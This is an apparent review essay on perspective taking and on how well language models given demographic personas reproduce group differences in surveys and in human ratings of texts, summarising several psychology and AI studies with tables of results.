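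The effect may also depend on culture. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *The cultural boundaries of perspective-taking*, found that perspective taking reduced stereotyping of the elderly among Americans but not among Singaporeans. They attribute this to how easily people in each society can form new relationships and leave old ones. People who expect to make new connections have more reason to look for what they have in common with a stranger.

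An earlier study by Wang, Ku and colleagues seems to contradict them, because Singaporeans who took a labourer's perspective came to see labourers as smarter and more analytical. Wang, Lee and colleagues point out that the instructions in that study drew attention to what participants had in common with the labourer, including being Singaporean.

### What stands out about the target

The detail about the labourer fits the rest of the evidence fairly well. People have a reason to start from themselves when they are told that he is a fellow Singaporean. They start from the stereotype when they see an elderly man who is obviously ill, or when they first read a few words from the stereotype. The Curtis portraits may also lead people to start from the stereotype, because the clothing and jewellery in many of them match what viewers have seen in films. Sherman and colleagues noticed that participants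 often described these details alongside a conventional narrative, as if the details justified it. But the researchers did not vary how stereotypical the portraits were, so this explanation is a guess.

The best-supported explanation for why the same instruction can have opposite effects is that the result depends on what stands out about the target, although the direct evidence comes mainly from Skorinko and Sinclair's experiments and the related dissertation. This explanation also suggests what to expect when people know only a group's name, which is all that many personas give a model. The students who imagined an underestimator also had only a name, and they treated the other group about as well as their own. But nobody has a stereotype of underestimators, so the students had little to draw on except themselves. People given the name "elderly" could draw on a stereotype they already have.

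## Does perspective taking make people more accurate about what others think?

Perspective taking can change how much people stereotype without helping them understand anyone better. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reported 25 experiments comparing people's guesses with what the other person really thought, which few researchers had done before. On average, people told to take another person's perspective were slightly less accurate than people given no such instruction. People who asked the other person what they thought were much more accurate.

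### Less bias can mean more error

A bias is a consistent tendency to judge in one direction, such as assuming that other people share your views. Correcting a bias improves accuracy only if the bias was making your judgments less accurate.

Suppose a woman rates each of four statements 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 and has to predict her husband's ratings. If she assumes that he agrees with her, she predicts 6 every time. If she tries to correct for her own view, she might predict 4 every time. The table shows how far off each prediction would be in two possible marriages.

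| Husband's real ratings | Average error if she predicts 6 | Average error if she predicts 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 3 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 3, 3, 3, 6 | 2.25 | 1.25 |

The correction makes her less self-centred in both marriages, but it makes her more accurate only in the one where the couple mostly disagree. Even there she has learned nothing about her husband. To be very accurate, she would need to know which statements they disagree about.

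Real couples often resemble the first row. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Hoch in which married people would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had assumed complete agreement. They also point out a problem with experiments on topics where two sides, such as buyers and sellers, are known to disagree. Almost any move away from your own view then brings you closer to the other side's, so perspective taking can seem to improve accuracy without giving you any insight into what the other side thinks.

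Dropping a stereotype can hurt accuracy in the same way. Suppose older people rate a statement 5 on average, a student believes they would rate it 6, and her own rating is 2. Imagining life as an older person might lead her to see older people as more like herself and lower her estimate to 3. She no longer exaggerates the difference, but her error has doubled from 1 to 2. This is a concern about Galinsky and Moskowitz's experiments, in which students came to describe the elderly as more like themselves. Eyal and colleagues note that age stereotypes may be the most accurate stereotypes that psychologists have identified.

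### Reading faces, smiles and lies

Most people expect perspective taking to help. Eyal and colleagues gave each of 336 online workers a description of one of eight tests of how well people understand others. They asked whether people who tried to take the other person's perspective would do better than people who simply took the test. About 68 percent chose the perspective takers, 16 percent chose the other group, and 16 percent expected no difference.

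The first 15 experiments compared these two groups on standard tests, with 1,103 participants. Depending on the experiment, people named the emotion in photographs of faces or body postures, judged what someone was thinking from a picture of their eyes, separated real smiles from fake ones, or decided whether someone on video was lying. Perspective takers did worse overall (effect size d = −0.26). The d statistic is on the same scale as Hedges' g. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means that about 60 percent of the control group did better than the average perspective taker.

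The loss in accuracy was small. On the test with 24 faces, perspective takers got between 0.1 and 1.6 fewer right, depending on the experiment. Few of the individual differences were statistically reliable, but perspective takers scored lower in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception was a test of fake smiles, in which perspective takers got 14.1 of 20 right, compared with 12.4 for the control group. In the experiment just before it, they did worse than the control group on that test, getting 12.2 right compared with 13.7.

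Participants do seem to have followed the instruction. Perspective takers reported trying harder to see things from the other person's side, and they took longer to answer. In four of the experiments they were also less self-centred on a separate puzzle. In the puzzle, a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside, and her sister moves it to a red one. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container. People who know where the violin is tend to overestimate the chance that she will look first in the red container, and perspective takers did this less.

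In the puzzle, participants know something that Vicki doesn't, so being less self-centred in any way helps them avoid assuming she knows it too. The other tests have no such built-in error, and the same instruction did not help on them.

However, it is hard to take the perspective of a stranger in a photograph, because you know only what the photograph shows about them. Perspective taking might work better between people who know each other.

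### Predicting partners and strangers

Experiments 16 to 24 tested that possibility with 825 participants. Most of them predicted how a romantic partner, or a stranger they had just met, would rate activities, films, jokes, artworks or opinions. In one experiment, business students played a manager and a senior partner in a performance review and guessed each other's impressions.

The number of exactly correct predictions was almost the same with and without perspective taking (d = −0.01). That count doesn't distinguish near misses from wild guesses, so Eyal and colleagues also measured how far off the predictions were. Perspective takers' predictions were reliably but only slightly further off (d = 0.16, where a positive number means more error). A third measure, the correlation between predicted and real ratings, shows whether people knew which items their partner liked more than others.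 It was slightly lower for perspective takers, but the difference could easily have been chance.

A researcher who ran only one of these experiments could have drawn the wrong conclusion. In Experiment 22, perspective takers predicted an average of 6.0 of their partner's 21 opinions exactly, compared with 4.9 for the control group. When Eyal and colleagues repeated the test with new couples, perspective takers got 4.0 right and the control group got 4.6.

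Most of these experiments also had a group who assumed that the other person saw things exactly as they did. These people projected their own views much more than the control group did, but were not reliably less accurate. Their own opinions seem to have been about as good a guide as whatever the control group used.

Most participants had little idea how inaccurate their predictions were. In the repeated test, control participants thought they had predicted 13.4 of their partner's 21 opinions exactly, nearly three times as many as they actually had. Perspective taking did not reliably change this overconfidence.

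Across all 25 experiments, perspective taking lowered accuracy (d = −0.23). Eyal and colleagues could not explain the drop, though they tried instructing people to think hard or to copy the other person's expression, among other things.

People in the control groups were also trying to predict the other person's answers, so they were already thinking about that person's point of view. The experiments therefore show that an extra instruction to do so doesn't help, but they don't test whether considering other people is better than ignoring them. A politician who remembers to think about what voters want may well write a better policy, even if doing so doesn't make the politician's beliefs about voters more accurate.

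### Asking instead of imagining

The last experiment compared perspective taking with perspective getting, which here meant asking the other person. Eyal and colleagues recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One member of each couple predicted how the other would rate 20 statements, such as "I would like to spend a year in London or Paris", on a seven-point scale.

Before predicting, the perspective takers spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, much as Galinsky and Moskowitz's students had done for the elderly man. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the 20 statements. The control group used whatever strategy they liked.

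| Strategy | Correlation with real ratings | Average error (points) | Exactly right, of 20 | Thought they had right, of 20 | Confidence (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own choice | 0.50 | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 | 7.30 |
| Take partner's perspective | 0.39 | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 | 7.05 |
| Ask about even-numbered statements | 0.65 | 1.15 | 7.4 | 14.5 | 7.00 |
| Ask about odd-numbered statements | 0.66 | 1.21 | 6.4 | 13.5 | 6.65 |
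| Ask about all statements | 0.81 | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 | 7.55 |

Perspective takers did worse than the control group on all three measures of accuracy, although only the difference in average error was statistically reliable. Each group had only about 20 couples. The benefit of asking was much larger and showed up on every measure.

Confidence, shown in the last two columns, did not differ reliably between groups overall. Participants who had just heard their partner's opinions were about as sure of themselves as those who had only imagined them. People who thought they had done well were also not reliably more accurate than people who thought they had done badly.

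Asking helps largely because it reveals the answer. People who asked about half the statements beat the control group only on the statements they had discussed, so the conversation had not given them a general insight into how their partner thinks. This is partly because the statements came from a list chosen so that a person's answer to one does little to predict their answer to another. The benefit should have spread further with related questions.

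But participants heard spoken opinions, not the ratings themselves, and had to turn them into points on a scale. Even those who asked about every statement guessed fewer than half of their partner's ratings exactly. Some of the improvement may also have come from the conversation changing people's minds. Couples who had discussed all 20 statements gave more similar ratings than control couples (correlations of 0.44 and 0.31), which would make guesses more accurate for anyone who assumed their partner agreed with them.

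The objection therefore makes the 0.81 much less surprising. It doesn't explain why perspective taking failed to help people who had shared their lives for ten years, or why people could not tell which method had worked.

Zhou, Majka and Epley (2017), in *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective*, found a similar mismatch without any conversation. Across five experiments, participants estimated how a stranger had felt about 50 pictures. They could either watch the stranger's face or look at the pictures themselves. Looking at the pictures made participants substantially more accurate, but they overestimated how accurate they had been when watching faces. People who look at the same picture rely on their own reaction, a kind of projection that works because people tend to react to the same picture in similar ways.

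### From one member to the whole group

If asking a person about half the statements doesn't help you guess their views on the other half, learning about one member of a group may not help much with the other members. *Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness* (Payne, Bird and Catmur, 2025) tested this with real people's social and political opinions.

In each round, a participant read how an earlier survey respondent had answered one statement. For example, the respondent might have strongly disagreed that their own gender is superior. The participant then predicted, on a five-point scale, the respondent's answer to a related statement, such as that no one should lose out on a job because of prejudice. The researchers counted the respondent as in-group if the participant agreed with them about the first statement, and as out-group otherwise.

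In the first experiment, 142 Americans each made 56 predictions. They chose the exact answer 44 percent of the time for in-group members and 38 percent of the time for out-group members. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Their average confidence differed much less between the two groups, at 73 out of 100 for in-group members and 71 for out-group members.

The researchers then went back over eight wrong predictions with each participant, four for each kind of group. Half of the participants learned that these predictions were wrong and what the right answers were. Everyone could then revise 16 of their predictions about other people. Those who had received the corrections were no more accurate than those who hadn't, but were less confident.

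In the second experiment, 90 participants found out whether each of 40 predictions was right, but not what the right answer was. They could then change the prediction. Accuracy rose for both in-group and out-group members.

Some of that rise was automatic, because ruling out one answer of five leaves only four. Someone who was right 45 percent of the time and picked at random from the remaining answers on the other 55 percent would reach:

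0.45 + 0.55 × 0.25 = 0.59

Participants beat this benchmark, which the researchers calculated separately for each person. This is weaker evidence of insight than it seems, because a participant who learns that "slightly agree" is wrong can sensibly try "strongly agree" next without knowing anything more about the person. The researchers also left out the 13 percent of trials in which participants kept an answer after learning it was wrong. And participants were revising an old prediction, not making a new one about the same person. The experiment shows that people will correct a mistaken belief about one person's answer to one question, even when that person disagrees with them, but not that they come to understand the person more broadly.

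The failure to generalise in the first experiment is not conclusive either. Eight corrections is very few, and Payne and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed their other predictions were right. The effects of more feedback about more people might generalise.

But it could carry over only so far, because members of a group disagree with each other. Suppose 60 percent of a group agree with a statement and 40 percent disagree. If you hear from one member and assume the next one thinks the same, you will be right 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), barely better than a coin toss. Even if you knew the exact split, your best guess for any one member would be "agree", which would be right 60 percent of the time.

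Asking more members does help with a different task, estimating the group's distribution of views. If you ask eight randomly chosen members of this group, your estimate of the share who agree will typically be off by about 17 percentage points. With 100 members, the typical error falls to about 5 points. The estimate covers only the question you asked, and these error figures assume random sampling. People rarely meet a random sample of a group they don't belong to.

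### How people picture the other side

Someone who takes the perspective of an out-group member has to start from what they already believe about the group. Research on American politics suggests that these beliefs often exaggerate differences.

*Perceiving Political Polarization in the United States* (Westfall, Van Boven and colleagues, 2015) used more than 20,000 responses to a national survey from 1970 to 2008. Respondents gave their own position on issues such as government spending, then placed the Democratic and Republican parties on the same seven-point scale. They typically placed the parties about twice as far apart as Democratic and Republican respondents really were. Both sides exaggerated the other party's position more than their own party's. Some of the excess may come from the wording, since a respondent asked to place "the Republican party" might think of its politicians,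 who may be further from the centre than its voters.

Wording is less likely to explain beliefs about who the parties' supporters are. Ahler and Sood (2017) found that people thought 32 percent of Democrats were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when the real figure was 6 percent. They also thought 38 percent of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when only 2 percent did. In both cases, people greatly overestimated how much of a party belonged to a group they associate with it.

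People can also see a large difference where there is almost none. In *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* (2022), Democrats and Republicans both rated the importance of democratic features such as fraud-free elections at about 90 out of 100. In the first of two studies, the real gap between the parties was less than 2 points, but Democrats expected it to be 32.

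Dias, Lelkes and Pearl (2024), in *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans' policy attitudes*, argue that people's bigger mistake is underestimating how much partisans' views vary. They asked Americans to place 20 imaginary Democrats and 20 imaginary Republicans on an 11-point scale for abortion, border control or gun control, which measured both where people thought the average supporter stood and how spread out they thought supporters were. The imagined supporters were less than half as spread out as real ones, and offering money for accuracy did not change this.

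In Dias and colleagues' nationally representative sample, people were about as likely to underestimate how extreme the average supporter is as to overestimate it. This seems to contradict the earlier research, but the difference is partly due to how researchers ask the question. In a separate experiment with online volunteers, some participants gave a single number for the average member of each party, while others placed the 20 supporters.

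| | Gap between the parties (points) |
|---|---|
| Single number for each party | 5.7–6.4 |
| Placing 20 supporters | 4.8–5.2 |
| Real gap | 3.0–3.7 |

Participants exaggerated the gap more when they answered with a single number than when they placed 20 supporters. Dias and colleagues think this is because extreme examples come to mind first and have more influence on a quick answer. Participants who placed 20 supporters tended to start with the extreme ones, which supports this explanation. But the volunteers who placed supporters still overestimated the gap, so changing the question removed only part of the exaggeration in that experiment.

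When Dias and colleagues combined everyone's imaginary supporters, the combined set looked much more like the real distribution. Each person had pictured a narrow cluster, but the clusters were in different places, so their errors partly cancelled out. Pooling many people's guesses can therefore give a reasonable picture of a group's range of views even when each person's guesses do not.

Partisans underestimated the spread of views in their own party almost as much as in the other party. Spread was measured as the standard deviation on the 11-point scale. Democrats underestimated it by 1.46 points for Republicans and 1.37 for their own party, while Republicans underestimated it by 1.59 points for Democrats and 1.55 for their own party.

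## When a language model answers as a group member, does it exaggerate group differences or shrink them?

A language model can do either. In one 2026 study, the same four models exaggerated the differences between countries with one kind of prompt and shrank them with another. Similarly, people exaggerate the gap between political parties and underestimate how much each party's supporters disagree with one another. A language model's answers also need separate checks for differences between groups and differences within a group.

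### Two claims from 2023

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) turned details about real respondents to American election surveys into short backstories and had GPT-3 predict each person's vote. According to *AI-generated survey data*, an online review of this research, the simulated votes correlated with the real ones at 0.90 to 0.94 across three elections. Associations between variables were also close to the human ones, with an average difference in Cramér's V of 0.026.

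Argyle and colleagues argued that a model given suitable backstories can reproduce subgroups' opinions. The evidence was good for presidential votes, but these are an easy case because the backstories included the person's party, which predicts the vote very well. The model's answers failed to match the votes of independents.

In the same year, Santurkar and colleagues compared models with American groups on a much wider range of questions. Even after steering, there were large gaps between a model's answers and those of the group it was supposed to represent. The two results are compatible, since a model can predict how Republicans vote without accurately predicting what they think about most other things. Both studies used models that are now outdated, and neither established whether the remaining errors made groups seem too different or too alike.

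### Two errors with one name

Researchers use "flattening" for two different errors. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) use it to mean understating the differences between groups (between-group shrinkage). They note that an earlier paper used it to mean making the members of one group too alike (within-group flattening).

Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another agree with a statement. Three simulations could get this wrong as follows:

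| | Group 1 agrees | Group 2 agrees | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| Simulation A | 95% | 5% | 90 |
| Simulation B | 95% | 92% | 3 |
| Simulation C | 51% | 49% | 2 |

In simulations A and B, nearly everyone in a group gives the same answer, which is within-group flattening. A also exaggerates the gap between the groups, while B shrinks it. Simulation C shrinks the gap without making the members of either group more alike. A paper that reports "flattening" could therefore be describing B or C, and some would use the word for A.

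### Political views that explain too much

The strongest evidence of exaggeration comes from Chen and colleagues, who applied the same procedure to two surveys. They took ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, on subjects such as happiness, gun permits and confidence in banks. They took another 16, asked in 63 countries, from the World Values Survey. For each question, they drew about 100 real respondents and gave their demographic profiles to four models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The American profiles included political views and party, while the international ones gave country, age, sex, education and whether the person lived in a town or the countryside.

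Each profile went into two prompts. One asked for a single answer, and the other asked the model to write down a probability for every possible answer.

Among real Americans, political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in answers about whether men should earn the money while women look after the home. In the models' answers, they explain 60 to 69 percent. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5 percent among real Americans and as much as 67 percent in the models. The share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranges only from 13 to 24 percent across seven political categories, so anyone relying on the simulation would have found a political divide that hardly exists.

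These are the most extreme results. The table shows the median excess, in percentage points of variation explained, across all the question-attribute pairs that Chen and colleagues could score.

| Model | US, single answer | US, probabilities | World, single answer | World, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1 | 10.4 | 10.7 | 10.3 |
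| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.0 | unusable |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 3.1 | 13.6 | 5.4 |

The American columns use at most 12 pairs, because this measure needs answers with a natural order and only three of the ten questions have them. Some of the probability results are also unreliable. Llama 3.1 8B failed to produce valid probabilities 57 percent of the time on the American questions and 85 percent on the international ones. Haiku failed 40 percent of the time on the international questions.

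Small samples can also inflate the models' figures, which come from about 100 simulated respondents per question, while the human figures come from the full surveys. If you sort 100 people into seven groups at random, group membership will explain about 6 percent of the variation (6/99), or about 1 percent with two groups. Some of the median excess on the American questions could therefore be noise, though chance can't come close to producing 67 percent. Confidence intervals from resampling the same respondents don't remove this upward bias.

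Chen and colleagues also measured exaggeration without using variance. For each question, they compared the gap between the highest and lowest group in the model with the same gap among real people. Depending on the model, the median gap was 1.3 to 4.1 times the real one on the American questions and 2.0 to 4.7 times on the international ones. These medians are probably too high, because small samples also inflate this measure. Seven groups of 14 people drawn from the same evenly split population would typically show a gap of about 36 points. But some individual gaps are too large for small samples to explain. When the question was whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real answers differed by under 5 points between education levels, while Sonnet's differed by 74.

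The models exaggerated the link between identity and answers, and this did not help them predict individuals' answers better than a simpler method. Chen and colleagues compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with a similar profile. On the American questions, the table was right 59 percent of the time and no model did better. On the international questions, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

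### Real differences that come out too small

Wang and colleagues found mostly the opposite. They used the answers of 1,000 members of the Pew Research Center's survey panel to 63 questions about economic inequality, and those of 1,513 Americans in the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) to 27 questions about national identity. Each model received 15 demographic details about a real respondent and eight of that person's answers to other questions, then predicted an answer the researchers had held back. The main results come from eleven open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers also tested three commercial models on the Pew questions.

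The researchers first listed the differences that the surveys support. Two groups had to differ by at least 5 percentage points in how many chose a given side of the scale, and the difference had to be statistically reliable. This gave 1,281 differences in the Pew data and 1,268 in the ISSP. A model reproduced a difference if its answers met the same test in the same direction, and reversed it if they met the test in the opposite direction.

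The median model reproduced about 42 percent of the Pew differences. Across both surveys, the typical difference in the models' answers was about a fifth of its real size (a median ratio of 0.21), so a real gap of 20 points would shrink to about 4. About one in nine of the differences the models produced were in the opposite direction from the real ones.

A survey report that relied on the models' answers could miss a group difference or reverse it. White panelists were 20 points more likely than Black panelists to say that reducing economic inequality should not be a federal priority, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven models showed atheists as more likely to say so.

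Wang and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on other panelists' answers to each question. Given the same profile and earlier answers as the language models, it reproduced 82 percent of the Pew differences, at about three quarters of their real size. The comparison is a little unfair to the language models, which had not seen any answers to the target question, but it shows that the information in the prompt was enough to recover most of the differences.

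In the Pew data, the median language model reproduced 76 percent of the 474 group differences in people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22 percent of the 807 differences in attitudes. The logistic regression reproduced 92 and 77 percent, so differences in attitudes are somewhat harder to predict, but not nearly enough to explain the models' failure. The median model also missed many large differences in attitudes. Among real differences of 20 points or more, it reproduced 92 percent for circumstances and 34 percent for attitudes.

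The pattern held for each of the seven attributes with enough differences to compare. These figures pool the eleven models:

| Attribute | Circumstances reproduced | Attitudes reproduced | Attitudes reproduced by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 59% | 23% | 82% |
| Education | 84% | 28% | 75% |
| Marital status | 71% | 27% | 80% |
| Income | 83% | 42% | 83% |
| Religious affiliation | 58% | 18% | 77% |
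| Religious attendance | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| Race or ethnicity | 82% | 46% | 86% |

The models reproduced differences in attitudes best for income and worst for religious affiliation, where the typical difference disappeared (a median ratio of 0.00). In the ISSP, the models' differences by ethnic origin were also near zero, and almost half of those they did produce were reversed.

The split between circumstances and attitudes was exploratory. Wang and colleagues got the idea from comparisons by race and had already looked at religious affiliation, so the rows for those two attributes aren't independent tests of it. The other five rows show the same gap, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of those two attributes.

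A further experiment suggests that the small differences did not come from the models paying too little attention to the demographic label. The researchers kept each respondent's earlier answers but swapped in a randomly chosen panelist's profile. The median model reproduced 36 percent of the Pew differences when they grouped the predictions by the profile in the prompt, and 12 percent when they grouped them by the respondents' real attributes.

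Income shows this most clearly. Panelists with household incomes of at least $100,000 are 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. With swapped profiles, the median model's predictions differed by 51 points between the two income labels but by only 2 points between people who really had those incomes, so the models were following the label. This worked for financial circumstances, although it slightly overstated the difference here. For attitudes, it mostly produced a difference that was too small or in the wrong direction.

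### One set of models, opposite errors

Chae and colleagues found both exaggerated and shrunken group differences in one experiment. They used six questions from the World Values Survey in six countries and a 50-item personality test in three. Four open-weight models, including two that Wang and colleagues also tested, each simulated 300 respondents per country with each of three types of prompt. The shortest described the person only as born and living in the country. Another expanded a one-line persona into a profile of someone from that country. The most detailed used demographic traits, personality, beliefs and habits drawn from a fixed list.

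Their measure starts with the Jensen-Shannon divergence between a country's distribution of answers, p, and the average distribution of all the countries, r:

D = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ r log₂(r/m), where m = (p + r)/2

D is 0 when the two distributions are identical and can't exceed 1. The human baseline, averaged over countries and questions, is small. Calculated from the paper's figures, it is about 0.02 for the World Values Survey questions, so real answers in these six countries overlap a great deal.

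The models' results, as percentages of that baseline, look more dramatic than the differences behind them, because D grows roughly with the square of the difference. If 60 percent of people agree in one country and 40 percent in another, each country's divergence from the average is about 0.007. If the figures are 70 and 30 percent, the gap has doubled but the divergence is about 0.030, roughly four times as large. Taking the square root of each result gives a better idea of how far the differences between countries were stretched or shrunk:

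| Prompt | Divergence as a share of the human level | Approximate size of country differences (real = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Country only | 184–501% | 1.4–2.2 |
| One-line persona, expanded | 44–99% | 0.7–1.0 |
| Detailed persona | 14–59% | 0.4–0.8 |

Every model exaggerated the differences between countries when the prompt named only the country, and shrank them when the prompt contained a detailed persona. The detailed personas preserved the least of what distinguishes one country from another, yet they fit each country's real answers best by one common measure in six of the eight combinations of model and survey.

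This result doesn't show that detail itself shrinks differences, because Chae and colleagues drew the traits in the detailed personas without regard to country. Simulated Kenyans and Germans therefore had the same mix of beliefs and personalities, and a model that followed those traits faithfully would make the two countries look alike. They acknowledge that this design may account for part of the result.

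With the short prompt, by contrast, all 300 simulated Germans had identical descriptions. If a model gives nearly the same answer each time it sees the same prompt, each country's answers cluster on one option, and countries that cluster on different options look further apart than they are. The model would then exaggerate differences between groups because it flattens differences within them, as in Simulation A. The study didn't measure within-country spread separately, so this is an inference from the design.

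### Why the studies disagree

Two teams gave language models similar information about people from the same survey panel and reached opposite conclusions about group differences. In 2026 the Pew Research Center built "digital twins" of members of its own panel, giving a model each person's demographic profile and earlier answers, much as Wang and colleagues did. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between subgroups and made some answers look nearly universal. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults, according to the overview of the same research, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026).

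The kind of question clearly matters within the study by Wang and colleagues, but it can't explain why its results differ from those of Chen and colleagues. Almost all of Chen and colleagues' questions were about attitudes and values. If models always shrank group differences in attitudes, those questions should have shown the most shrinkage, but they showed exaggeration.

**The choice of model** explains some of the variation but can't explain all of it either. In the Pew data, the typical difference ranged from 0.01 of its real size for Qwen2.5 7B to 0.85 for Gemma 4 31B. Larger models came closer to the real size in all five families that Wang and colleagues ran at two sizes, while Chen and colleagues found that the larger model in each family usually exaggerated more. Both trends would follow if larger models respond more strongly to a demographic label. They would then come closer to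 the real size where smaller models respond too little, and overshoot it elsewhere. But Qwen3.5 27B produced differences at 0.64 and 0.49 of their real size in Wang and colleagues' study, and about twice their real size when Chae and colleagues gave it only the name of a country. Both studies used the same model, so something else must have changed the direction of the error.

The eight earlier answers that Wang and colleagues put in the prompt could have outweighed the profile. The researchers tested this with seven of the models, which reproduced 40 percent of the Pew differences with no earlier answers and 42 percent with all eight. This mostly rules out that explanation, at least for the number of differences reproduced.

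The measure accounts for part of the conflict. The share of variance that identity explains can be high just because a model's answers hardly vary within each group, so a model could look like a caricature by this measure without widening any gap between groups. But Chen and colleagues also found wider gaps. And in Suchecki and Florès's simulation of European survey respondents, identity still explained too much after they rescaled the models' variation to the human scale.

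The studies also count different differences, which may matter more than the choice of statistic. Wang and colleagues checked only differences that exist among real people, and they took direction into account. Chen and colleagues included questions on which real groups hardly differ, and variance explained ignores direction. An invented example shows how one model could produce both findings:

| Question | Real difference (points) | Model's difference (points) |
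|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | −6 |
| 3 | 2 | 28 |
| 4 | 0 | 26 |

Under Wang and colleagues' rules, only the first two questions count, and the model shrinks one difference to a fifth of its size and reverses the other. If you ignore direction and use all four questions, the real differences average 8 points and the model's average 16, so the model seems to exaggerate twofold. Both descriptions are correct because the model shows differences on the wrong questions.

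Chen and colleagues found some evidence that this happens. On the international questions, 28 to 41 percent of the comparisons for Sonnet, Haiku and Llama 70B showed a gap of at least 25 points where the real groups differed by 10 or less. Sonnet also picked the wrong group as the most extreme in half of the American comparisons and 72 percent of the international ones. Small samples probably raised all of these figures. Nobody has applied both sets of rules to the same answers, so we don't know how much of the conflict this explains.

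**The attribute** is another plausible explanation. The most striking exaggerations in the American data involve political views, and Wang and colleagues' profiles included neither party nor ideology. Models may distinguish liberals from conservatives much more sharply than Catholics from atheists. But politics can't be the only attribute that models exaggerate. Chen and colleagues' international profiles had no political information, and the gaps were still too large. A direct test would add party to Wang and colleagues' profiles and rerun the comparison.

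**How researchers turn a model's output into an answer** could also change the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the probabilities that the models gave to each option. They suggest that taking one answer per respondent, as Pew did, might make a common attitude look nearly unanimous and enlarge the small differences they found. Whether this happens depends on how the model picks its answer. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 0.6 for one group and 0.4 for another. If it draws answers in those proportions, the gap stays 20 points on average. If it always gives its most likely answer, everyone within a group answers the same way and the gap becomes 100 points. With probabilities of 0.75 and 0.55, the same rule makes everyone in both groups agree, and the gap disappears.

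The Claude models behaved nearly this way when prompted for a single answer. When Chen and colleagues repeated that prompt on the American questions, only 1.1 percent of Sonnet's answers and 2.6 percent of Haiku's changed. Asking for probabilities instead should therefore have reduced the exaggeration. It did for Llama 70B, most clearly on the international questions, where the excess fell from 13.6 to 5.4 points. For Sonnet, it made almost no difference on the international questions, and the excess rose from 8.1 to 10.4 points on the American ones. Taking a single answer may amplify a model's stereotypes, but Sonnet also exaggerated differences when it stated probabilities.

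## Does a demographic profile bring an AI judge closer to the group it names?

A demographic profile usually doesn't bring the kind of model people normally use as a judge closer to the group it names. In the most detailed test so far, adding a profile made almost no difference on average, and it made the match worse for some groups. The match worsened most for Black raters. Judges told to answer as a Black person matched Black raters less closely than judges given no profile.

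Occhipinti and colleagues ran this test on 43,402 ratings that 971 people had given to 7,210 English texts. The raters had used five-point scales to score how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite workplace emails were or how intimate tweets were. The judges were 23 open-weight models from five families, with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, trained only to predict text. The other twelve were instruction-tuned, which means they were trained further to follow requests, and eleven of those were counterparts of the base models. Each profile gave one or two facts about a rater's gender, age, race or education.

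### Whose ratings a judge matches without a profile

Without a demographic profile, every base model and most instruction-tuned ones matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters. On the similarity score s, which runs from 0 to 1, the average gap between White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. That is like moving 36 percent of a base model's probability, or 19 percent of an instruction-tuned model's, one step further from Black raters' answers. With the tasks pooled, every model also matched college-educated raters best. Scores for men and women differed by less than 0.01.

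Results vary somewhat within the pooled figures. On offensiveness, the White-Black gap in instruction-tuned models shrank to 0.023, and nine of the twelve models were closest to raters with no education beyond high school.

Part of the racial gap comes from having few Black and Asian raters, because s tends to be lower against a single rating than against several. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept one random rating per group for each text, the base models' gaps shrank a lot and a few reversed. The instruction-tuned models' racial gaps also shrank but remained in every model.

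Other studies found a similar gap. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi et al., 2023, since updated with models from 2024) compared nine models' ratings of offensiveness and politeness with group averages. The models were generally closer to White raters than to Black or Asian ones. This comparison has the same weakness, though, because averages over a few people are noisy. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs et al., 2024) avoided this problem by using individual ratings. GPT-4o and Claude were 0.19 to 0.22 points further from Black raters than from White raters on offensiveness, and 0.14 to 0.15 points further on politeness. The study found no reliable difference between the models' distance from men and their distance from women.

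These three studies are not fully independent, because they all took their offensiveness and politeness ratings from the same American collection, POPQUORN. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, without profiles, on five collections of ratings of offensive or hateful language. Only the Black-White gap appeared in all five. Differences between men and women changed direction from one collection to another.

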